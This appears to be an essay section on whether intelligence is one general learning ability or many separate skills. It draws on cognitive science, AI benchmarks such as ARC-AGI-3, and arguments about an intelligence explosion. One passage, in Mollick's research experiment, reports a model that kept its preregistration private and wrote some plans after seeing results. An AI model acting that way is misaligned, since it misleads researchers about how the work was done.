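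Experiments on face recognition show how hard it is to separate inheritance from experience. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported that infant monkeys he had raised for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects, which suggests that they had inherited some idea of what a face looks like. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys they had also raised without letting them see faces looked at hands more than at faces, and didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally specialise in faces. The studies conflict over whether the preference is inborn, but the later one is good evidence that a highly specialised part of the adult brain can depend on the right experience.

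A collection of inherited faculties also needs some way to produce new skills. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that language does this by letting people combine information from separate faculties. In experiments from the 1990s, she and Linda Hermer hid a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned toddlers around until they lost their bearings. The toddlers used the shape of the room to choose a corner but ignored the blue wall, which would have shown them which of two corners with the same shape was the right one. Adults used both clues, but they tended to make the toddlers' mistake when they had to repeat a stream of speech while searching, possibly because they needed words to combine "left" with "blue".

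Later experiments weakened this explanation. In a larger room, toddlers did use the coloured wall, although they had no more language than before. But even if Spelke is right about language, her proposal supplements the inherited faculties with a general way of combining knowledge, so it differs from the single-algorithm view mainly in how much of intelligence it attributes to the general part.

### Culture and the children who miss it

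In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests involved physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. Others involved social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans did a little worse. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right, while both ape species got only 33 to 36%.

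If humans had a better general-purpose procedure than other apes, we might expect children to do better on the physical tests as well as the social ones. The researchers concluded that children have a special talent for learning from others, which gives them access to all of their culture's knowledge. But the social tests may have favoured the children, because humans ran them. Children also develop a lot after the age of two and a half, so equal scores on physical problems at that age are weak evidence about adults.

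The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that this talent matters more than individual cleverness. One of his examples is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and separate it, then leave part of it for two days before baking it. Boiling would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the small amounts of poison left could damage someone's health over years, so a cook who skipped the long process wouldn't soon notice anything wrong. Probably nobody worked out the whole method alone, and those who use it needn't know why it works.

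The example shows that a group can have knowledge that none of its members could have discovered. This doesn't mean that any learner would do as well in the same culture. In the late 1940s two American psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words. Apes are badly suited to speech. Later apes were taught signs instead, and they learned a fair number but very little grammar. Culture seems to amplify an ability that humans already have, which may be broad or specific to learning from others.

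Chollet's 2017 essay took the argument from culture further by citing feral children, who he says become "effectively animals". In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky argues that a species' genes are likely to come to rely on anything that is always present in its surroundings. The visual cortex doesn't develop properly without light, for example, but genes could still supply most of the plan for it. Yudkowsky thinks that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, humans could well have evolved eyes that send the brain made-up shapes to practise on. Human children have nearly always grown up among other people, so they never had to evolve the ability to develop alone.

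This reply is right that knowing a child needs company isn't enough to infer how much information the company provides. The cases are also weak evidence because many of the children had suffered severe neglect, and some may have had disabilities before they were abandoned.

A study in Romania avoids that last problem by randomly assigning half of 136 young children in institutions to foster families. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with about 73 for those who had stayed under institutional care and about 109 for local children who had never lived in an institution. Foster care therefore raised IQ substantially, though it didn't close the gap. But the institutions deprived children of affection and attention as well as teaching, so we can't tell from this study how much of the damage came from missing culture.

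Yudkowsky adds that human civilisation had no outside teacher, so people had to invent the first tools, words and proofs themselves. Culture explains much of what a particular person can do, but that culture must have come from human learning and invention.

### Whether practice at one thing helps with another

If people had one general ability that grew stronger with use, training it on one task should help with very different tasks. Psychologists call this far transfer. Many studies of far transfer used exercises for working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind at once. In one common exercise, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier.

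Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined results from 87 publications on working-memory training. People got better at the exercises and at similar memory tests, but they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when compared with groups that had done some other activity. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses covering more than 20,000 people and several kinds of training, including music and video games. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average gain on tasks unlike the training was zero. The street vendors in Recife fit the same pattern, since only part of the arithmetic they could do at the stall carried over to the test.

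These findings are strong evidence against the muscle theory, but they don't count for or against (b). A learning procedure can turn practice into skill without itself getting any better. In that case, weeks of memory exercises would make someone better at memory exercises, just as weeks of French would make them better at French but not at chess.

Schooling seems to be different. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. Many of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age or cut-off dates for starting school to separate the effect of education from the abilities of those who stay longer. Schools teach reading, calculation and ways of organising a problem, which are useful in many subjects and in IQ tests. The gain may therefore consist of these skills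 rather than an improvement in the general factor. If so, people can become more versatile through what they learn, even when their way of learning stays the same.

### How much the genes can specify

A different approach is to ask how complicated the inherited part of human intelligence could be. Nielsen estimates this by comparing humans with chimpanzees:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. It differs from the chimpanzee genome at roughly 125 million of them.
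2. Each base pair has four possible values, which takes two bits to record, so the difference comes to 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of the difference affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits.
4. English text carries about one bit of information per letter. The difference is therefore equivalent to about 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible.

He compares this with the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain. If it took ten numbers to describe each connection, a full description would need about 70 quadrillion bits, half a billion times as many as the genetic difference. So the genes can specify only a broad plan and some rules for growth and learning, not each connection, and experience or chance has to determine the rest.

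The figure of 125 million bits isn't a strict upper limit, because humans might share the most important principles with chimpanzees, though Nielsen guesses that they don't. The whole genome gives a safer limit of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is still some ten million times less than the description of the connections. However, much of the genetic difference probably has no effect, so the part that matters could be much smaller than Nielsen's figure.

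The limit is evidence against the genes specifying every detail of the mind, but not against inherited faculties in general. If 125 million bits were divided equally among a thousand faculties, each would get the equivalent of 25,000 words, enough for a fairly detailed plan. The estimate is therefore compatible with either one learning procedure or many.

It gives only modest support to claim (c), that the procedure is short enough to discover as an insight. A group of specialists could perhaps understand 25 million words between them, as Nielsen suggests, but nobody would come up with them as a single idea. He recommends that researchers act as if a very simple algorithm exists, but he doesn't believe a program of a thousand lines or fewer will ever produce intelligence.

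The main objection to Nielsen's count is that it leaves out what the fertilised egg contributes. DNA has an effect only inside a cell that can read it, much as the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. But similar cellular machinery builds livers and chimpanzee brains, so it probably contains little that is specific to human intelligence.

Experience is a more serious omission. Suppose a child hears 10 million words a year for 18 years. At Nielsen's rate of five letters a word and one bit a letter, that is 900 million bits, about seven times his figure for the genetic difference. Most of it will be about everyday matters, but some will be advice on how to think, such as "check your answer" or "try an easier case first". The size of the genome therefore limits how complicated the inherited procedure can be, but is a much weaker guide to the methods an adult ends up using.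 A machine with the same abilities would need both the procedure and the methods. Books contain far more words than any child hears, but they don't include a teacher correcting a particular child's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry the 2.

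## What current AI systems show about generality

Like an animal, a large language model combines a learning procedure with what that procedure has learned, and engineers can measure the size of each.

### Procedure, weights and data

The main stage of training repeats four steps:

1. Take a passage of text and hide what comes next.
2. Have the network give a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.
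3. Reveal the real next token, and calculate how each connection strength, or weight, would have to change to make that token more probable.
4. Change all the weights slightly in that direction.

Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is", and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 20%. One round of training might raise this to 21%. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text.

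Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines and trains a language model in about 600 lines of Python, although it relies on the PyTorch library. At 40 characters a line, that is 24 kilobytes. The 405 billion weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes, more than 30 million times as much. That model was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text, most of it written by people.

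The single-algorithm view, in senses (b) and (c), is about the training procedure, so it doesn't require the weights to be simple. But the procedure can't produce much without informative data. The same network trained on random letters would learn only how often each letter occurs. A defender of the contextual view can therefore argue that language models owe most of their skills to human culture, much as Henrich argues that people do.

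Training also gives the network a way of learning that nobody programmed. If you tell a chatbot that in a made-up code "cat" becomes "dbu" and "dog" becomes "eph", then ask for "sun", it can work out that each letter moves one place along the alphabet and answer "tvo". Its weights don't change while it does this. Researchers call this in-context learning, and a chatbot relies on it to pick up the rules of an unfamiliar game. The training procedure behind this ability fits in 600 lines, so the procedure is a fair candidate for (c), but the ability itself lies somewhere in billions of weights and nobody can yet describe it briefly.

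### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton argued that methods exploiting growing computing power keep beating methods that rely on expert knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to program a master's understanding of positions, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of moves. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that, rather than their own discoveries, researchers should build into machines only the methods for making discoveries, chiefly search and learning.

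DENDRAL's designers reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Sutton's, but they were using 1960s computers. If computing power doubles every two years, a general method becomes about 30,000 times faster in 30 years without any added knowledge of chemistry. That matches the largest gain from their special rules for amines. Sutton's claim is about the long run, so a chemist who needs an answer this year may still do better with the rules.

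Rodney Brooks, who built the robot Allen, replied within days that human ingenuity had only moved into the design of the networks. People no longer told vision programs what a cat looks like, but they designed networks to recognize a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. In 2020, Google researchers tested how much this kind of design matters. They cut pictures into small patches and fed them to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as if the patches were words. With about 1.3 million training pictures, the transformer did worse than networks designed for vision. With 300 million, more than 200 times as many, it did as well or better, so enough data could replace that piece of human design.

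AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed from AlphaGo Zero in 2017, is the best-known example of one method learning several skills. Its network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. A search uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network's estimates alone would suggest. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the games' results, which improves later searches. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. With almost the same settings, it also beat leading programs at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But DeepMind supplied the exact rules and trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess couldn't play Go.

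DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need to be given the rules of a task. It learns to predict what will follow each action, then practises on sequences of events generated from those predictions. Hafner's team used a single configuration for more than 150 tasks, from video games to simulated robots, and reported better results than methods designed for particular kinds of task. In Minecraft, it learned without human examples to find diamonds, which requires first gathering wood, making tools and smelting iron. The researchers made this somewhat easier by rewarding twelve milestones along the way and making blocks break faster than usual. As with AlphaZero, each task had its own network.

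DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a single network with one set of weights. It converted words, pieces of images, button presses and robot arm movements into one kind of token, and predicted the next one. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. However, it learned most of these tasks by imitating recordings of specialised programs.

AlphaZero and DreamerV3 are good evidence that one learning procedure can acquire very different skills, which makes it plausible that a machine's intelligence could come from a single general-purpose learning algorithm. Gato shows that the skills can share one set of weights, though with some loss of quality. None of the three systems learned anything close to the range of things a person can learn.

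### General models against specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but deny that it favours general systems. They expect researchers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a program that predicts how proteins fold, but they expect the program itself to still benefit from specialising in proteins. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed for this task. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it.

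AlphaFold fits their distinction. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped much of the geometry that engineers had built into AlphaFold 2, but it still worked only on molecules. The change also fits Sutton's essay, because the simpler program handled a wider range of molecules, including DNA and many small ones.

In olympiad mathematics, general models caught up with specialised ones within a year. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each solved five of the six, enough for gold. Both read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contestants' time limit.

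This is evidence against a general rule that specialists win, but the contrast between general and specialised systems was weaker than it looks. DeepMind had given Gemini good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems. Harmonic's specialised system, which writes proofs that a computer can check, also solved five problems in 2025. General models have since started writing such proofs too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours.

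Robotics is a harder test, because much of what a robot needs to know isn't in books. On the RoboDojo benchmark, an AI system uses camera images to control a simulated robot with two arms. Fable 5.2 outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots, according to Anthropic's announcement, which is quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives its score as 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for the previous version and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 did not outperform all of the specialised systems, and these are the developer's own results in a simulation. But Anthropic says that the improvement extends to robot tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model, which someone who believes that "specialisation wins" would not expect.

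Anthropic staff also tested general models on a real four-legged robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the company's best model couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the people had completed. The people weren't robotics experts, and Ilie and colleagues say language models are still far from solving robotics.

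In chess, the specialized program Stockfish has regained the lead from more general methods. It added a small neural network in 2020 and has since mostly finished ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. But Stockfish's developers have trained that network partly on Leela's games, so some of Stockfish's strength comes from the more general method.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that seemingly general models are collections of specialists inside. Many large models contain parts called experts and send each token through only a few of them. A model whose experts divided the work by subject would resemble DENDRAL, but the developers of Mixtral, a model of this kind from December 2023, found no obvious division by topic when they checked which experts handled text from biology, philosophy and other fields. A single training procedure also sets the weights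 of all the experts and determines which tokens go to which expert. This is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a mind whose parts all serve many skills.

They also doubt that models which produce one token at a time can manage long tasks, because errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of completing 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. This calculation assumes that the system can't notice and repair its mistakes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 built a simple operating system from an empty folder in eight days, using over 1,000 copies of the model to write, test and review code, and that the result starts up on a laptop. If the report is accurate, the model must have repaired many errors.

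Specialists therefore keep an advantage on some tasks, especially where specialized data or speed matters. But a general learner can also produce specialists when needed. According to Anthropic, the version of the new model that it offers to approved biologists found a new method for predicting the structure of capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies. The method was accurate for 28 of the 34 capsids the model attempted. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend aiming for a system that quickly learns any useful task. Such a system would be a general learner, although they prefer to avoid the word "general" and expect the system to need several kinds of model.

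### Uneven abilities

The uneven abilities of general models are better evidence for the contextual view. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines artificial general intelligence as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that definition. From one request, the model worked out, without public instructions, how to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a game console, and wrote six games for it.

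The model did less well when the goal was vague. Mollick asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, but make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it didn't identify any of them on its own. Mollick isn't sure whether the weakness was in the model or in his instructions.

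Mollick also asked the model for original research. It found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, but later business activity did not rise comparably. The idea was clever, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study, or publicly commit to a plan before seeing the results. The model kept its plans inside the project instead of making them public, and wrote some of them after earlier results were in.

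These gaps may partly reflect how developers train models. After the main stage of training, they use reinforcement learning in environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. Software can score a program by running it and a calculation by checking the answer, but it can't easily score taste or the judgment of when to stop adding analyses. Environments also take a lot of human work to build. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year.

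A model's abilities therefore depend a great deal on what its developers had it practise. This supports the middle form of the contextual claim and counts against (d). It isn't a reason to reject (b), since a single learning procedure will produce uneven skills from uneven practice.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

An AI model's performance can vary with its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a task, even when its weights stay the same. In September 2026, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, got very different results with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series of tests that Chollet began in 2019.

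ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games with no instructions. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with people playing it for the first time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on games that the organisation doesn't publish:

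| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

"Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much private reasoning the model does before it acts. Suppose that on move 12 Astra reasons that a blue block moves only when the player stands beside it. In the Standard harness, Astra can use this reasoning on move 13 only if it wrote it in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and compresses the older part when the record gets too long (compaction). The Standard harness makes Astra roughly like Otto, who relies on a notebook, while the Provider Adapter makes it more like Inga, who relies on her own memory.

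The table shows that Astra, oddly, did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which are kept.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the published games with the official harness and 38.3% with private reasoning and compaction switched on. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own settings, but it fairly points out that it trains its models to work with them. It also estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of them, it means that every game is solvable by people, not that a typical person gets full marks.

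A defender of the contextual view can cite this as strong evidence, because the same weights scored about 36 points higher at maximum effort when the software around them changed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a ranking of models means little unless it specifies the harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

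But 62.7% is still eight times 7.8%, and the harness can't explain that difference because both models used the same kind. The Provider Adapter also contains no information about the games; it supplies memory, which is useful for almost any task. Henry Molaison would have done badly at these games too if he had forgotten the rules he worked out, and we would still explain other people's better scores by something in their heads. The result supports the middle form of the contextual claim but gives little support to the strong form, that intelligence isn't a property of the agent at all.

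Some other harnesses supply more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan its moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 95% on the published games. Zeng and colleagues measured this themselves, on games that anyone can study in advance, and they reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. Still, a rise from 13% to 95% is too large to dismiss. It suggests that the model already had most of the skills it needed, and that people supplied a method for organising them. People also supplied the General Problem Solver's tables, but this method is much more general.

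Astra seems to need less of this help, so a newer model can do for itself some of what an earlier one needed from its context. Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects and plans in each game. When ARC Prize let it run code in a different harness, it wrote its own tools, including a maze solver, a program for fights and one that predicted patrols' movements. In July, researchers had to tell a model to program the rules of a game, but by September a newer model did something similar unprompted.

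With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems solved. Needing fewer actions means that Astra learned from less experience of the game itself than people did. Chollet's 2019 measure depends partly on that experience, but also on what a system has built in before the test, and Astra's training may have included a huge number of other games.

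Since Astra's release, the team behind the open-source harness Strands Agents has reported a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The higher figure is self-reported and may come from the published games, so it isn't clear that the two scores are comparable.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. This matters for the dispute about relevance because the games test whether a model can discover a hidden goal, which older tests rarely did, but not whether it can decide what is worth doing when nobody has chosen a goal.

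### Whether general intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 *Nature* article, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. On their account, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of thinking, because no person is perfect or has mastered every field, and an intelligent alien wouldn't think like a human. Their evidence included a study in which people who chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a human judged the AI to be the human 73% of the time.

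They are right that critics often set a standard no person could meet, but someone still has to choose how much breadth and depth is enough. Mollick set his threshold at the level of most experts on most computer tasks, and found that an even newer model narrowly missed it. ARC Prize's standard is a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra meets it. If general intelligence is a matter of degree, current models have a good deal of it, and the disagreement over whether it has arrived is mostly about where to set the threshold.

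The *Nature* article also leaves open what produces these abilities. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", by using a few ideas to solve many problems. The inverse square law, for example, describes how gravity, electric force and the loudness of sound weaken with distance. They thought language models were more like "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

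In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) responds that people are also more like the calculators. One of his examples is a classic 1980 experiment in which psychologists asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had just read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version, only 3 of 15 people found the solution without a hint that the story was relevant. In another version, the psychologists gave the hint and everyone found the solution.

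Human experts are often no more flexible than current AI systems. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters remember positions from real games extremely well, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that general intelligence might be an "archipelago of experts", a huge number of separate skills with few connections between them. He argues that if brittle experts count as intelligent, a machine made of millions of specialised modules should too.

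Kilov gives good evidence against the idea that human skill consists mainly of a few deep principles. But his evidence is about skills people already have, and it doesn't explain how one person can become a radiologist and another, with much the same brain, a bridge champion. A single learning procedure could have produced all of these separate skills. In the tumour experiment, the hint helped people so much that their difficulty must have been in noticing the connection rather than in using it. Kilov says that noticing such connections takes knowledge of the subject, which is plausible, but people can learn that too.

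The archipelago and the claim in *Nature* are therefore compatible, because a machine with enough islands could have all the breadth and depth that Chen and his co-authors require. A task far from anything in the machine's training would distinguish an archipelago from a general learner, since the archipelago would have no island there and the general learner should still make progress. Astra's results on hidden games favour some general ability to learn, but they aren't conclusive, because a model with extensive practice at other puzzle games would already have islands nearby.

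### An experiment to separate the accounts

Correlations between benchmarks can't decide this, for the same reason as with the dice. An experiment would have to change one thing and see what else changes. It could go like this:

1. Invent several unrelated subjects after a model's training has ended, such as a board game, a language and the chemistry of an imaginary planet. Keep them secret, so that no developer can train on them.
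2. Measure how many examples the model needs to reach a fixed level in each, always with the same harness.
3. Give one copy of the model extra training on existing board games, another the same amount on existing languages, and a third the same amount on more of its ordinary data.
4. Measure all the copies on the invented subjects again.

Suppose the original model needs 100 examples of each subject. The two accounts then predict different results for the copy with extra training on board games, beyond any gain in the third copy:

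| Account | Examples needed for the new game | Examples needed for the new language |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 60 | 60 |
| Many separate abilities | 60 | 100 |

The result would probably fall somewhere in between, for instance at 60 and 85, and the size of the second improvement would show how general the ability is. Researchers could also make the invented subjects less and less like the training data. If performance depends mostly on separate skills, it should drop sharply at some distance from the training data rather than decline gradually.

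In a small-scale 2025 study, Maggie Huan and colleagues trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics and then tested them on other subjects. A copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved on those subjects, while a copy trained to imitate written solutions often got worse. Whether the training carried over therefore depended on the method as well as the subject. But the other subjects weren't new to the model, so the study measured existing skills rather than how quickly the model could learn new ones.

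A failure to transfer wouldn't refute (b), just as the results of memory training in people didn't. The experiment would show whether a trained model has one general *ability*, but the same training procedure could have produced a model with or without one. To test the procedure, researchers would see whether it could teach a different subject to each of several untrained networks, as they did with AlphaZero and DreamerV3 within games and simulations.

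The full experiment would also need a developer's cooperation. Outsiders can invent new subjects, but they can't tell how much those subjects differ from what a model was trained on, because the leading companies don't publish their training data.

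## How the question bears on arguments about AI risk

Some arguments about AI risk depend heavily on whether a machine has one general ability or many separate ones. They may rely on (b), that one learning procedure acquires all of an agent's skills, or (c), that people could discover this procedure as a short insight, or (d), that one number can rank agents. Several well-known arguments rely on none of these claims, so the question has little bearing on them.

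### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He favoured building it, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early.

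Good's definition is stronger than his argument requires. A machine that designed AI systems better than people do could start the process even if it couldn't cook or write a sonnet. It could also be a collection of specialized programs like DENDRAL, one for designing chips, one for writing code and one for choosing experiments. So the argument doesn't depend on (b), (c) or (d).

It does need the improvements to keep coming. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to the machine's skill at design, and each later redesign adds a fixed multiple of the gain before it:

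- If the multiple is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20.
- If it is 1, every redesign adds 10 points, which is steady progress.
- If it is 1.2, the first ten redesigns add about 260 points and the next ten add about 1,600.

We can't infer the multiple, or how long each redesign takes, from Good's reasoning. A defender of the contextual view can accept every step of his argument and still expect a slow process, because each redesign might need a year of experiments.

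### Few insights or many

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias. They held a live debate in June 2011, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive rise in an AI system's abilities). The live debate was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into particular topics. That issue is very close to the question of whether (c) is true.

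Yudkowsky expected a few insights into the architecture of minds to matter most. He thought a small team that found the last of them might, within weeks or even hours, turn an unimpressive program into one that surpassed everybody. Hanson expected AI to need an enormous amount of content, meaning facts, methods and tricks that many people had built up over time. He thought firms would trade this content, so no single project would get far ahead, though the whole economy might grow very fast.

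Their disagreement was older than the blog. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted in 1998, Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false. Today the central ideas of a language model would fit on a few pages, and someone who read them still couldn't build a leading one. But that is partly because the reader doesn't have billions of dollars' worth of chips, so Hanson's test can give the wrong answer when a few insights do account for most progress.

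*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the predictions in the debate to see whose were better. The main ones have turned out roughly like this:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written store of facts, a promising route? | No | Yes | No |
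| Would AI need much human-made content? | Little, given the right architecture | A great deal | A great deal, as training text |
| Would AI systems reuse each other's parts? | Rarely | Often | Seldom, though some models learn from others' outputs |
| Would one small project get far ahead? | Quite possibly | Very unlikely | No, several large companies are close together |

A reader commenting on the same post said Yudkowsky was right about reuse, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch, and Hanson was right about human content. Newer models learn more by trial and error than models did then, but they still start from human text.

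The first two rows favour learning over hand-written knowledge, which supports (b) somewhat. The third and fifth rows count against the idea that a short insight is enough. But Yudkowsky's central forecast was about what happens once an AI system can do AI research well, so the record up to that point can't settle it.

### A simple core that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, still expects something close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2008. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that large language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he takes to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. He also points out that the same brain design produced farming, computers and rockets. This is a very direct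 statement of (b) and (c).

He goes on to make some striking estimates:

1. Once a program with this core does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take about 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, implies millions.
2. Training the program will take perhaps a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. One graphics card of the kind people buy for games might be enough.
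3. The whole change will take at most two years and might happen within a single training run, before anyone has put the program to use.

Byrnes reaches this conclusion without assuming an intelligence explosion. He thinks a program good enough at AI research to improve itself would already be good at everything else, so self-improvement would only speed up the last stage of development.

Byrnes's argument that so little work remains rests on a comparison with AlphaZero. A language model imitates human writing, so it reaches human knowledge quickly and then has trouble going further. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game. Designing a program that could reach the level of a skilled player this way took a lot of work, but making it far better than any player took very little more. He expects the same of a program that learns as the brain does. But a program can't practise running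 a restaurant against itself millions of times, so it might pass human level quickly in mathematics and slowly in running a restaurant.

He also cites deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one. A language model trained on no grammatical language wouldn't create one. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader responds with a 2017 experiment in which simulated agents, starting from random settings, invented signals for the objects and actions around them. Their signals were much simpler than a human language, so the experiment only partly answers his point.

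Other readers doubt that a better algorithm exists. Several networks with quite different designs now perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that most gains come from size and data. One reply is that all these networks learn by predicting text and could have reached a limit of that approach.

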